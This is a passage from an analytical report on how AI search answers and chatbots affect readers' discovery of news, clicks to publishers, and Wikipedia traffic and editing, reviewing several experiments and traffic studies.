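The per-reader figures also have a selection problem. They include only people with at least two articles or answers, which is 30% of the ordinary group but 61% of the AI group, because each answer counts towards the minimum. The 5.55 and 4.58 figures therefore come from somewhat different kinds of reader. The audience-wide figures don't have this problem and show smaller gains.

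The evidence for a shift towards less popular topics is stronger. The ten most popular topics' share of all reading fell by 4.4 percentage points, or by 2.9 points when only opened articles are counted. People with AI answers therefore opened a slightly less mainstream set of articles.

Whether readers ended up with more in common is less clear. The average similarity between two readers' topics rose, but a pair scores zero if either person read nothing measurable, and AI answers reduced the number of people who read nothing measurable. Among pairs in which both had read something, similarity rose if each article counted as a mixture of topics and fell if each counted as one topic. Two people who both read about immigration may also have read different facts and opposite opinions.

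### What the topic counts miss

None of these measures records whether a reader found something without looking for it. A golf fan who searches for golf news and reads it increases reading on less popular topics, but didn't find the article by chance. Topics are also so broad that an obscure investigation into a federal agency might count as US national politics, one of the most popular topics, so the experiment can't show whether little-read or old articles gained readers.

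Readers with AI answers asked about topics at least as popular as those other readers asked about, and slightly more popular on some measures. The articles cited in the answers also covered subjects at least as popular as those in the ordinary results for the same query, although the researchers had usable lists for only about a quarter of the AI group's searches. So neither the questions nor the lists explain why readers with AI answers opened less mainstream articles. The data fit two possible explanations. The summary may have drawn readers' attention to an article they would have scrolled past, which would be a kind of chance discovery. Or the answers may have told them enough about the big stories that their remaining clicks were for smaller ones.

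After a search, readers sometimes go to the home page or a section page, where they see headlines they did not ask for. They did this after 15.5% of searches in the ordinary group and 10.8% in the AI group. The drop per reader was smaller because the AI group searched more. Readers in the ordinary group averaged 0.27 browsing visits (1.75 × 0.155), compared with 0.24 in the AI group (2.26 × 0.108), a difference of about 10%.

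The experiment counted articles that people opened from the home page. It did not count headlines they noticed without opening, or the titles and snippets in the list of results, but it counted displayed AI answers in full. The measures therefore include what people could see in passing in an AI answer but not on a page of headlines, where much chance discovery happens.

The setting also limits the result. The AI group still had the full list of articles under the answer, whereas a chatbot mostly replaces the list. All the articles came from one newspaper, whose editors had already decided what was worth covering. Lee and colleagues point out that on Google or Perplexity, people could read about more topics while the citations and visits went to fewer publishers. The extra searches gave Post readers more chances to open a Post article, but on Google or Perplexity they would stay with the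 engine.

### Automated serendipity

Researchers had an earlier, similar surprise with ordinary search. In *Automated Serendipity*, Fletcher and Nielsen (2018) used the title phrase for algorithms that expose people to news sources they would not otherwise have used. They analysed a 2017 survey of about 2,000 people each in Britain, the United States, Germany and Spain. Depending on the country, 12% to 26% of people had typed keywords about a news story into a search engine in the previous week.

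The searchers used more news sources in all four countries. In Britain and Germany, just under half of them had used both a left-leaning and a right-leaning source in the past week, compared with 25% of everyone else. Their mix of left and right was more balanced in three countries and not significantly different in the United States, although Fletcher and Nielsen had expected search to favour the side people already preferred. The researchers matched searchers with similar people who didn't search, controlling for age, education and interest in news, among other things. But a one-off survey can't show that search caused the variety, since curious people may both search more and read more widely. Google was one of the project's 14 funders, none of which took part in the analysis.

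A follow-up study partly answered that objection. The Reuters Institute's *Why people that use search, social, and aggregators have more diverse news diets* describes how it tracked British people's computers for a month in 2017. In weeks when a person used search more than usual, their news came from a wider mix of outlets. The likely reason is that people have strong habits. Almost half of the stories they went to directly came from the BBC, compared with 15% to 20% of those they reached through search engines, social media and news aggregators. People who search will often click on a top result, which may come from a paper they never visit directly.

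The comparison that mattered in 2017 was between search and people's own habits, and an AI answer engine that cites several outlets might also do better than habit. But the benefit came from clicking through to an unfamiliar outlet, and a reader who stops at the answer sees at most the outlet's name beside a link. We can't tell from the Post experiment whether seeing the name is enough, because every link led to the Post. Fletcher and Nielsen wrote that search might lose this benefit as results pages changed.

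### Experiments closer to the question

Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 directly measure how often people find things they weren't looking for. The closest is an eight-day trial in *Learning by Chatting?* (Mittal, Blodgett and Liao, 2026). The researchers had people learn about nutrition and meal planning with either ChatGPT or Google, and told the Google group to add "-ai" to each search to remove the AI Overview. Participants kept a diary of how they had looked for information. The researchers marked each entry that described browsing, which they defined as casually seeking information in areas of interest without a specific need.

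Browsing appeared in 62 of the Google group's 140 entries (44%) and in 9 of the ChatGPT group's 98 (9%). ChatGPT users also began with a narrow question much more often, in 33% of entries compared with 4% for Google users. One ChatGPT user asked how much of each nutrient to eat given their height, weight and activity, while a Google user searched for the recommended amounts in general. ChatGPT's memory narrowed the answers further by tailoring advice to the user's earlier chats, even when the question was broad.

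Some of the missed material mattered later. On a question comparing animal and plant sources of protein, 57% of the Google group and 21% of the ChatGPT group answered correctly. One participant had noticed that ChatGPT assumed everyone ate meat. The groups' total scores, 12.9 and 11.6, did not differ significantly.

The trial was small. Each group started with 40 people, but only 21 finished in the Google group and 14 in the ChatGPT group. Those who stayed may differ from those who left. Mittal and colleagues warn against treating the diary counts as measurements. Even so, a gap of 44% to 9% is large, and it is consistent with the smaller fall in browsing at the Post. The trial also assigned each person a tool for the daily task, whereas people ordinarily choose their own.

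Most chatbot use happens alongside a search engine, and people who combine the two seem to visit a wide range of websites. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) recorded the browsing of 308 Americans. Those who used AI chatbots visited an average of 17 websites in sessions with only a search engine, 21 in sessions with both, and about six in sessions with only a chatbot. The chatbot-only sessions were also shorter, so they may have been for simpler tasks. In a second, larger panel, the number of different websites people visited rose after they started using chatbots. These people chose for themselves whether to use AI, and the records don't show which visits were chance discoveries.

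AI answers may also narrow what people do with their reading. Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) summarises seven experiments by Melumad and Yun with 10,462 participants. People learned about a topic from either AI summaries or web links, then wrote advice about it. Those who had used AI wrote shorter advice with fewer facts, and their advice was more alike, according to infoDOCKET's *AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025). This was so even when the underlying facts were identical. Lee and colleagues treat more overlap between readers as common ground, but it can also mean that fewer people bring anything different to a discussion.

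### Building chance into an answer

Libraries have long tried to preserve chance finds. A reader who looks for one book on a shelf also sees the books beside it, and library software such as Ex Libris's Virtual Shelf imitates this on screen. Wink (2026), a research data librarian, argues in *Cultivating Serendipity and Protecting Night Science* that a failed search is useful in a similar way, because people come across related sources while refining their question. An AI tool that answers right away removes the need for this. Wink would rather teach researchers to value slow searching than add surprise to AI tools.

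A reader from Atypon, a publishing-technology company, disagreed in the comments, arguing that a person can browse only the journals in front of them, while AI could connect papers from distant fields. Atypon has been exploring a "serendipity engine" to do this, which the commenter said was at an early stage. The hope is reasonable, but so far it has more support from tests of models than from tests of readers. *Assessing LLMs for Serendipity Discovery in Knowledge Graphs* (2025), for instance, tests whether language models can find relevant, new and unexpected answers in a database of medical knowledge, with the aim of finding new uses for existing drugs. A good score would show that a model can find surprising connections, but not that it would offer them to someone who asked a plain question.

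Research on serendipity is somewhat further along for recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films or songs, though *Multi-Objective Recommendation in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) describes it as limited for the newer, generative kind. One obstacle has been that researchers define serendipity differently. *What Is Serendipity?* (2025) drew on interviews with users to describe it as an unintentional encounter with something that feels fortuitous, refreshing and enriching. *The Serendiptionnaire* (2026), a questionnaire that builds on those interviews, dropped the requirement that the encounter be unintentional. People who open an app to discover music are looking for something new, yet a song that broadens their taste still seems like a lucky find. By that standard, a search at the Post could also be serendipitous if the answer led somewhere the reader did not expect.

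The questionnaire also allows a find to score negatively for enrichment, which matters when designing answer engines. Adding loosely related links could easily make an answer engine more surprising, and the topic counts in the Post experiment would show greater variety even if readers found the links useless. The obvious next test is to randomly assign readers to an ordinary answer, an answer with a few such links, or a plain list, and ask them what they found and whether it was worth finding. No published experiment on answer engines seems to have done this yet.

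## Clicks: what readers stop opening

An AI answer can cite a site and still send it almost no visitors. On Google, a reader who gets enough from the AI Overview may not click any links, which is called a zero-click search. The sites the answer drew on then lose the advertising income from a visit and the chance to show the reader anything else.

One randomised experiment directly measures the loss of clicks. The better-known figures come from publishers' traffic records, which are also affected by other changes over the same period.

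### An experiment that hid the overviews

For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026), Agarwal and Sen built a Chrome extension that could remove the AI Overview from a Google results page and move the other results up to fill the gap. In January 2026 they recruited Americans through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their main browser, and to have visited at least 25 different websites in the previous 20 days. That left 1,065 people, fewer than the about 1,500 planned in the trial's registration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*.

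The extension randomly assigned 396 participants to ordinary Google search, 374 to Google without AI Overviews, and 295 to Google's conversational AI Mode, and recorded their browsing for two weeks. It also detected when Google had produced an overview that the extension then hid, so the researchers could compare searches that produced overviews in the first two groups. Google produced an overview on about 42% of searches, close to the other estimates for 2026.

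| | Ordinary Google | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches with an overview** | | |
| Clicks to other websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Zero-click searches | 72% | 54% |
| **Searches without one** | | |
| Clicks to other websites per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Zero-click searches | 50% | 47% |

The overviews cut clicks by 38% and raised the number of zero-click searches by a third. The figures are 39.8% and 34.5% in a June revision of the paper, according to PPC Land. As a check, the lower half of the table covers pages that the extension did not change, where the two groups behaved almost alike. The 38% is a net loss, because the count includes clicks on outside links anywhere on the page, including the overview's own citations.

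The 38% applies only to searches that produce an overview. Across all searches, people clicked 0.64 times per search without overviews and 0.52 times with them, a fall of about 19%.

Nearly all of the effect came from overviews at the top of the page, where Google puts more than 80% of them. There, clicks fell from 0.60 to 0.32 per search. When the overview sat lower down, hiding it made no difference. But Google may place overviews lower on different kinds of search, so moving them all down might not restore the clicks. The first ordinary result lost the most, falling from 0.23 clicks per search to 0.12. Most of the results below it also lost about half of their clicks, but they started with only a few hundredths of a click per search.

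Ad clicks stayed at about 0.02 per search in both groups. Google therefore kept its paid clicks while other sites lost free ones, although the experiment was too small to detect a minor change in such rare clicks.

At the end, both groups rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and the ease of finding it at 4.0 or 4.1 out of five. Agarwal and Sen conclude that the overviews divert traffic without measurably improving the experience. That is a fair reading, but the survey asked about Google as a whole, and over 95% of people either had not noticed a change or weren't sure. Ratings this general could easily miss a small convenience on some searches, though they are evidence against a large one.

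The experiment lasted only two weeks and included only paid participants using desktop computers. The loss of clicks might be larger on phones, where an overview can fill the whole screen. The effect was larger for people over 37 (0.32 clicks per search, compared with 0.18 for younger people) and for those comfortable with AI tools (0.28, compared with 0.15 for the rest). The loss could grow if more people become comfortable with AI tools.

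People in AI Mode clicked even less, 0.36 times per search, although the researchers counted a whole conversation as one search, which should have raised the figure. But many of them left the study or installed other extensions to get their old results page back. Those who stayed rated the search experience between 2.9 and 3.2. Because the dropout was selective, the comparison is only suggestive.

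### Pew's browsing panel

The most widely quoted figures on clicks come from Pew Research Center, which recorded the browsing of a panel of 900 American adults in March 2025. Chapekis and colleagues found that people clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link cited in the overview on about 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of pages with an overview and 16% of pages without one.

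These figures can't show that the overviews caused the difference, because Google chooses which searches get one. Someone who asks how many ounces are in a pint will probably leave quickly whatever the page looks like. Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length of the search, whether it began with a question word, whether it had both a noun and a verb, and each person's habits. After these adjustments, the odds of a click on the simplest searches were still about half as high when an overview appeared (e^−0.68 ≈ 0.51), and the gap narrowed as searches got longer. But such adjustments don't capture how easily a sentence can answer the question.

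In the experiment, when overviews were hidden, searches that would have had one led to an average of 0.61 clicks, and other searches led to 0.66, so the two kinds of search differ little in how much people click. Pew's method of comparing searches with and without an overview, applied to the ordinary group alone, would give a gap of 0.25 clicks, nearly the same as the effect the experiment measured. Pew's comparison was probably about right on the size of the fall, although Google has since extended overviews to many more searches.

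The 1% figure for cited links is less reliable and could well be too low. Pew collected copies of the results pages on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks after the searches, and counted only the first three cited links. AI Overviews change their sources often, so some people may have clicked a link that was missing from Pew's copy.

The two studies also differ widely on how often people click at all. In the experiment, 28% of searches with an overview led to at least one click. Pew looked only at the next page each person visited, while the experiment logged every click and recruited active desktop users. An estimate from the analytics company SparkToro is closer to the experiment's. It calculated that up to 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to the open web, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*.

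### Small sites after people adopt chatbots

A chatbot can reduce visits to websites by replacing the search. Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, studied this using records from Comscore, a company that measures web audiences, of the desktop browsing of about 1.2 million people in 2022 and 2023. They identified 2,041 chatbot adopters, defined as people who had used one for three consecutive weeks.

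People who take up chatbots differ from people who don't, so the researchers compared each week's new adopters with people who adopted later. They also adjusted for each person's use of email, shopping and news sites, since people who spend more time online tend to use all kinds of sites more.

For about 20 weeks after the first burst of activity, the adopters' searching barely changed. Then it fell by 7.1 searches a week from an average of 32.7, or 22%. Their total browsing did not fall detectably, but its distribution changed. The researchers left out the email, shopping and news sites, ranked the rest by traffic and divided them into four groups with roughly equal traffic. The table gives average weekly page requests per person before adoption, and the change from week 20 onwards.

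| Sites in the group | Requests before adoption | Change | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 832 | +102 | No |
| 39 | 943 | −64 | No |
| 821 | 1,396 | +426 | No |
| About 4.5 million | 1,154 | −482 (−42%) | Yes |

The 42% is a rough estimate. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 78%. Visits from search engines fell by 21% at the sites that received the fewest of them and by 26% across all sites outside the top 500, but both results are significant only at the 10% level. There is reasonable evidence that smaller sites lost some visits, but the size of the loss is uncertain.

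The five-month delay makes an unrelated cause less likely. A new job or course might lead someone to start using a chatbot and to browse differently, but their browsing would usually change at once. Padilla and colleagues also reassigned the adoption dates at random and, as expected, found no effect.

The study can show only so much about obscure sites because it counts every website outside the 867 most visited in the ranking as small. A site with a large audience can therefore fall into the same group as one with few visitors. The researchers say they can't tell whether specialist sites with original material suffered as much as sites that had little to offer. Hardly any chatbots searched the web or gave links in 2022 and 2023. Today's chatbots do both, which could return some visits.

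These results seem to conflict with the panel mentioned earlier, in which people visited more distinct websites after they started using chatbots. Both can be true, because a person may visit a few more sites and still load far fewer pages on the small ones.

### Where the 34% and the 60% come from

VandeHei wrote in *Publishers are losing Google traffic as AI answers replace links* (July 2026) that Google Search traffic to publishers had fallen 34% over the past year, and that small publishers had lost 60% of their search referrals over two years. Both figures come from Chartbeat, which sells traffic-analysis tools to publishers, though people often credit them to Axios, the news outlet VandeHei runs. Axios first reported them in *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (March 2026).

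The 34% compares page views from Google Search in December 2025 with those in December 2024. By the time of the July column, the "past year" had been over for seven months. Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026) breaks the loss down by the size of the publisher, counting all search traffic:

| Publisher | Average page views a day | Change in search traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Large | More than 100,000 | −22% |
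| Medium | 10,000 to 100,000 | −47% |
| Small | 1,000 to 10,000 | −60% |

Axios reports these changes as covering two years, but Chartbeat's column heading is "YoY Change" (year over year). The text beside it discusses the past two years, and Chartbeat's *Pageviews are down, but AI's impact is complicated* repeats the numbers without giving a time period. So it is unclear whether small publishers lost 60% in one year or two.

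The Reuters Institute reported a very similar fall of 33% in Google Search traffic to more than 2,500 news sites between November 2024 and November 2025, according to the University of Oxford. The two figures are not independent, because both come from Chartbeat data.

A "small" publisher in these data may have 300,000 page views a month, and it uses a professional analytics service. The data don't include sites like a local historian's, which may have fared even worse or may have had few search visits to lose.

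AI Overviews can account for only part of these falls. If each overview removes 38% of clicks, overviews would have to spread from none to about 90% of the searches that lead to publishers in order to cut traffic by 34% (0.34/0.38 ≈ 0.89). They spread much less than that. Similarweb's figures were 15% of American searches in mid-2025 and 43% a year later, which would reduce clicks by about 11%:

(1 − 0.43 × 0.38) / (1 − 0.15 × 0.38) ≈ 0.89

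Publishers depend more than shops do on people searching with questions, which bring up overviews more often, so their loss should be larger than 11%. But if an overview cuts clicks by 38% per search, even overviews on every search couldn't produce a 60% fall. Either overviews hurt small publishers' links far more than the average link, or there were other causes. There is some evidence for other causes. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, found that click rates fell by 41% in a year even on searches without an AI Overview, and UCLA Anderson Review describes the cause as unclear. Some readers have also moved their questions to chatbots, and Google regularly changes how it ranks sites.

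Total traffic held up much better. Average weekly page views across Chartbeat's network fell by 6%, from 7.64 billion in 2024 to 7.19 billion in 2025, which the company considers normal after a year of major elections. Page views from ChatGPT more than tripled, but all chatbots together still accounted for less than 1%. Visits from emails, apps and private messages rose from 7% of traffic to 10%, and readers clicked more often from one page of a site to another. These gains can partly make up for lost search visits at publishers with loyal readers, but not at sites that people know only through Google.

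### Publishers' accounts and Google's reply

Ziff Davis, which owns CNET and PCMag, told investors in November 2026 that its organic Google referrals had fallen by about 37% (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*). AI Overviews had displayed its sites 2.7 billion times, ten times the number of clicks the company received (Rijo, 2026, *Ziff Davis loses 37% of Google traffic*). A year earlier, the company had said that roughly 17.5% of its revenue depended on search traffic (Digiday, *Publishers swap traffic angst for strategy in Q3 earnings*). If that revenue falls in step with search visits, a 37% drop would cut total revenue by about 6.5%.

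People Inc., which publishes People and Allrecipes, lost 26% of its core web sessions, but its digital advertising fell by only 8% and its licensing revenue rose by 49% to $52.7 million (Rijo 2026, *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions*). Small sites rarely have anything comparable to license. Xu and colleagues note that the music site Stereogum blamed AI Overviews for the loss of 70% of its advertising revenue, and that the travel blog The Planet D closed after its traffic fell by 90%.

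DMG Media, the owner of the Daily Mail, reported the steepest fall, telling Britain's competition regulator that click rates had dropped by as much as 89%, according to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). That figure is the worst case, not the average, and it measures click rates rather than visits. A survey of premium American publishers found a median fall of 10% in Google referrals over eight weeks in mid-2025. Business Insider lost 55% of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025, a period that began two years before AI Overviews existed.

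Google disputes reports that clicks have fallen steeply. In *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, Reid (2025), the company's head of search, wrote that total organic clicks to websites had been "relatively stable" over the year to August 2025. Reid also wrote that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", after which the user does not quickly go back, and blamed the reports of steep declines on flawed methods, isolated examples and losses that preceded the AI features. In 2026 Reid added that AI mostly removes "bounce" clicks, where people open a page, take one fact and leave (Search Engine Land's *Google's Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*). The Decoder pointed out that Google had not released detailed figures to support its position.

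Google's total clicks could hold steady despite the loss found in the experiment if people searched more. Offsetting a 19% loss per search would take about 23% more searches (0.64/0.52 ≈ 1.23). In the experiment, people with overviews made 98 searches in two weeks, about five more than people without them, which could easily be chance. They still made fewer clicks in total. But two weeks is too short to reveal a habit that grows over years, and Google's total could also hold steady if clicks moved from publishers to shops or forums. Timing may matter too, because Reid wrote in August 2025 and Chartbeat found that the decline was sharpest after the middle of that year.

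Google's argument about quality is strongest if overviews remove only bounces. If 40 of every 100 clicks were bounces and overviews removed 38 of them, the share of satisfying visits would rise from 60% to 97%, while their number stayed at 60. The experiment's April 2026 draft could not test this case because it did not cover how long people spent on the pages they opened, which it left for a later version.

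Even then, the websites would lose money. Xu and colleagues detected display advertising on at least 50.6% of the pages that AI Overviews cited, and a reader who stays for ten seconds usually sees some of it. Readers can also learn that an obscure site exists by visiting it briefly for one fact.

### A page cited in 10,000 answers

A page can be cited often in AI answers and still get few visits. Suppose 10,000 people get an AI answer that cites nine pages, roughly the average number in an AI Overview in late 2025, and 1% of them click one of the links. If those 100 clicks are split equally, each page gets about 11 visits, even though it was cited 10,000 times.

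Assuming equal shares overstates the clicks that pages low on the list get. If a layout shows three links and puts the other six behind a button, the three visible links might get about 33 of the 100 clicks each and the other six none.

An ordinary result near the top still gets far more clicks than a cited link. In the experiment, the first result below an overview at the top of the page got 1,200 visits per 10,000 searches, compared with 2,300 when the overview was hidden. If cited links get 11 visits per 10,000 answers, a site that lost those 1,100 visits would need citations in another million answers to replace them. The experiment's participants clicked more than Pew's did, so the real ratio may be smaller, but even at triple the rate for cited links, the site would need more than 300,000 answers.

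Some sites do better than the example. Cyrus Shepard estimates that 0.9% of his site's appearances in AI answers lead to a visit, which is 90 visits per 10,000 appearances rather than 11. At either rate, the shift towards lesser-known sites that two of the three audits found in Google's citations brings those sites very few visits.

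## Wikipedia and Stack Overflow: visitors and contributors

Volunteers write many of the pages that AI answers draw on. According to Pew Research Center's *Wikipedia at 25* (2026), Wikipedia runs no advertisements and relies on donations and mostly volunteer editors. It therefore loses no advertising income when it loses a visit, but people who never visit the site don't see its donation banners or notice and correct mistakes in its articles. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, and the forum site Reddit also depend on visitors who write posts.

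Researchers have measured the loss of visits to Wikipedia fairly well. They know much less about whether fewer readers lead to fewer contributors. The three sites have fared very differently.

### The same articles in English, German and French

Google gave AI Overviews to all its American users in May 2024, but did not bring them to Germany until March 2025 or to France until July 2026. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses that gap to estimate how many visits Wikipedia lost because of the overviews. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, publishes monthly counts of the visits each article gets from search engines. The paper tracks these counts from December 2023 to December 2024 for both language versions of 499,927 articles that exist in English and German, and 530,873 that exist in English and French.

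The method, difference-in-differences, uses the German or French version to estimate what would have happened to the English one without AI Overviews. Suppose search engines sent an English article 1,000 visits a month before the launch and 900 after it, while visits to its German version fell from 200 to 190. The English article kept 90% of its visits and the German one kept 95%. Since 0.90/0.95 ≈ 0.947, the English article lost about 5.3% relative to the German one.

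The researchers' regression does this for all the pairs at once:

E[Rᵢₗₘ] = exp(αᵢₗ + δₘ + β · Englishₗ · Postₘ)

Here Rᵢₗₘ is the number of visits that search engines sent to article i in language l in month m, and E[…] is its expected value. αᵢₗ accounts for how popular the article usually is in that language, and δₘ accounts for anything that affected both languages in that month. Englishₗ is 1 for English pages and 0 for the others, and Postₘ is 1 from May 2024 and 0 before. So β measures the change in English pages after the launch relative to their counterparts. As a percentage, this change is 100 × (e^β − 1).

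| English compared with | Article pairs | β | Change in English search visits | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 499,927 | −0.0561 | −5.45% | −7.6% to −3.3% |
| French | 530,873 | −0.0494 | −4.82% | −7.3% to −2.2% |
| Japanese, to July 2024 only | 315,054 | −0.1806 | −16.53% | −18.3% to −14.7% |

The intervals in the last column are calculated from the paper's standard errors. Averaging the German and French results gives a fall of 5.14%, or about 100 million visits a month. English articles in the study still received about 1.85 billion search visits a month after the launch.

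The 5% is an average over all search visits to these articles, including visits from countries without AI Overviews and from searches that did not produce one, so the loss when an overview does appear must be much larger. In the experiment that hid AI Overviews, an overview reduced clicks by 38%. At that rate, a 5.14% fall would mean that overviews appeared on about 14% of the searches that would have led to English Wikipedia (0.0514/0.38 ≈ 0.135). That is plausible for 2024, since Pew's panel saw overviews on 18% of American searches the following spring.

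Wikipedia's total loss of traffic could be larger than its loss of search visits. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research showing that about 40% of Wikipedia's traffic comes from people moving from one article to another. A reader who never arrives from Google doesn't make those further visits either, but the public data don't show which internal clicks began with a search.

### How firm the 5% is

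The comparison works only if English and German (or French) visits would have moved in step without AI Overviews. The researchers found no statistically significant steady drift between the languages in the five months before the launch. They also tested a false launch date of March 2024 and found no significant fall, so the decline did not begin early.

A month-by-month analysis showed that English articles were gaining on their French versions by nearly 1% a month before the launch. If that trend had continued, the loss against French would be about 11% instead of 5%. The German comparison had no such trend and gives about 5% either way. Five months is a short period for establishing a trend, so I would not put much weight on the 11%, but the trend suggests that the 5% French estimate is unlikely to be too high.

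The researchers also tested how much unrelated drift would undo their result. For German, the fall remains statistically significant if the drift in each month after the launch was up to 40% as large as the biggest monthly swing before it. For French, the limit is 35%. The test allows this much drift in each of the eight months after the launch, and the drifts can add up, so the total can exceed these monthly limits.

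The estimate from the comparison with Japanese is three times as large, and seasons may explain part of the difference. This comparison had to end in July 2024 because Google launched AI Overviews in Japan in August. Average search visits per English article fell 15% from the winter and spring months to May through July, while visits to the Japanese versions rose 1.5%. Many American students finish their school year in May or June, but Japanese schools stay open until late July. The regression removes seasonal swings only when both languages share them. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan treat the Japanese result as evidence about the direction of the effect and leave it out of their average.

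A February 2026 draft estimated the loss at about 15%, a figure people still quote. It compared English with Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese, and counted all page views, not just visits from search engines. Only some views come from search, so search visits would have to fall by more than 15% to produce that loss, unless other traffic fell too. The later estimate of 5%, from a comparison with two European languages, is more believable.

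Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that Google disputes the use of referrals as a measure. A referral is a visit the site can trace to the page the reader came from.

### Why the study says little about obscure articles

To protect readers' privacy, Wikimedia does not publish a monthly count for an article if search engines sent it fewer than ten visits. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan paired English articles with their German or French versions and kept a pair only if both versions had a published count in all five months before the launch. Each comparison therefore covers only around 7% of English Wikipedia's roughly seven million articles. The missing ones include most of those on minor rivers, local politicians and forgotten novelists.

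The remaining articles are fairly busy. In the Japanese comparison, the median English article received 1,034 search visits a month before the launch, and a quarter received 253 or fewer. The average was 5,836 because a few articles have very large audiences.

The busiest articles also have the most influence on the estimate, because the researchers wanted to know what happened to Wikipedia's total traffic. If an article with 100,000 visits a month loses 5% of them, the total falls by 5,000. Fifty articles with 100 visits each would have to lose every reader to have the same effect. A regression on the logarithm of visits would give a percentage change the same weight in busy and quiet articles, which the researchers say is closer to the response of a typical article. So little-read articles could have lost much more or much less than 5% of their visits. The researchers could rule out only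 one problem, the missing counts for articles that fell below ten visits after the launch. They tried several assumptions about those counts, and the estimates hardly changed.

Obscure articles may also lose readers indirectly. Many people probably reach them through links in better-known articles, so when fewer people visit those articles, fewer will find the obscure ones.

### Wikipedia's traffic beyond AI Overviews

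In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation announced that human page views had fallen by about 8% from the same months of 2024. Around May 2025, the foundation had noticed unusually high traffic that looked human but turned out to come from bots built to avoid detection. It improved its detection system and reclassified traffic from March to August, which produced the 8% figure, according to Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise*. If the 2024 figures still include some disguised bots, the real fall was smaller than 8%.

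The foundation named AI search and social media as likely causes. Several other counts show declines, but they cover different periods and measure different things. *Wikipedia at 25* (Henner, 2026), a personal essay by a former chair of the foundation's board, compares all page views in 2016 and 2025. DataReportal's *Digital 2025* uses Similarweb's estimates of visits. *Wikipedia's traffic drop* (Villa, 2026) has the most recent data, from a sample of 5,000 of the roughly 40,000 articles that Wikipedia's editors list as the most important.

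| What was counted | Period | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page views, all Wikimedia projects | 2016 to 2025 | −9% | Henner |
| Visits to wikipedia.org | March 2022 to March 2025 | −22.7% | DataReportal |
| Views of important articles, eight languages | 2016–2019 to the year ending March 2026 | −26% | Villa |
| The same articles, English only | 2016–2019 to the year ending March 2026 | −15% | Villa |

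English Wikipedia lost the least of Villa's eight languages, and Spanish and Portuguese lost the most. This weakens the case that AI explains most of the decline, because English speakers got AI Overviews first and have used chatbots heavily. It doesn't contradict the 5% fall relative to German and French, which covers only eight months after one change to Google, but it means other causes have been reducing traffic for longer. Villa suspects that language models are the largest cause, alongside social media, apps and changes to Google's ranking, but deliberately draws no conclusion.

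The pattern by subject is a better clue to the cause. In all eight languages, views of articles on mathematics, physical sciences and technology fell the most, by 43% to 85%, while biographies and geography held up best. The February draft by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found nearly the opposite for AI Overviews, with the largest losses on culture articles and much smaller ones on science and technology. So AI Overviews probably don't explain the decline in maths and science reading. Chatbots might explain it, since people use them for homework and technical problems, but Villa's baseline ends in 2019, so the figures can't separate changes before ChatGPT from those after it.

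### From readers to editors

In Henner's account, Wikipedia gains contributors when readers notice an error or a gap in an article and click "edit." Readers also matter to existing editors, because an audience is part of the reward. The Wikimedia Foundation has warned that fewer visits may mean fewer volunteers and donors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*.

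New registrations fell 36%, from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, while the number of edits rose 37%. Henner reads this as a smaller group of people doing more work. Registrations fell four times as much as page views over the same period, so a shrinking audience can't be the main reason for the drop. Much of the period was also before ChatGPT was released.

In April 2020, during the pandemic, page views jumped by 25% and new registrations by 28%, which is some evidence that readers and registrations move together. But people stuck at home also had more time to edit, so the extra registrations may not have come from the extra reading. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite stronger evidence from a 2011 study by Zhang and Zhu, who looked at Chinese Wikipedia after the authorities blocked it in mainland China. They found that contributors outside the block wrote less once much of their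 audience had gone. That loss of readers was sudden and very large, and a gradual loss of 5% may not have the same effect.

Three studies have looked for an effect of ChatGPT on Wikipedia editing. Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, asked whether editing declined on the articles that ChatGPT could best replace. They had GPT-3.5 write an encyclopedia entry from the title of each of 2,206 popular English articles created since January 2020. They labelled an article "similar" if the GPT-3.5 entry was closer to it in meaning than the median. They compared the year before ChatGPT's launch with the year after.

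In the first six months of an article's life, similar articles lost about 29,000 views and about seven edits a month relative to dissimilar ones. The fall in views is clear, but the fall in edits is significant only at the 10% level, and articles older than ten months showed no significant effect on edits. The losses are relative because activity on dissimilar articles rose after the launch, while activity on similar ones hardly changed.

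Another reason for doubt is that nearly all the articles in this comparison were new, and most appeared after GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021. That data could have covered an older subject that only recently got an article, but not a new event. The difference between the groups may therefore be due more to news events than to ChatGPT.

Reeves, Yin and Simperl (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement*, compared Wikipedia editions in languages from countries where ChatGPT was available with those from countries where it was not. They found no significant change in the number of editors on English Wikipedia. Visitor numbers rose in both groups, by 8% for English, but generally rose more where ChatGPT was unavailable. King's College London's *Fears of Wikipedia's end overblown but challenges remain, warn researchers* describes this as slower growth rather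 than decline.

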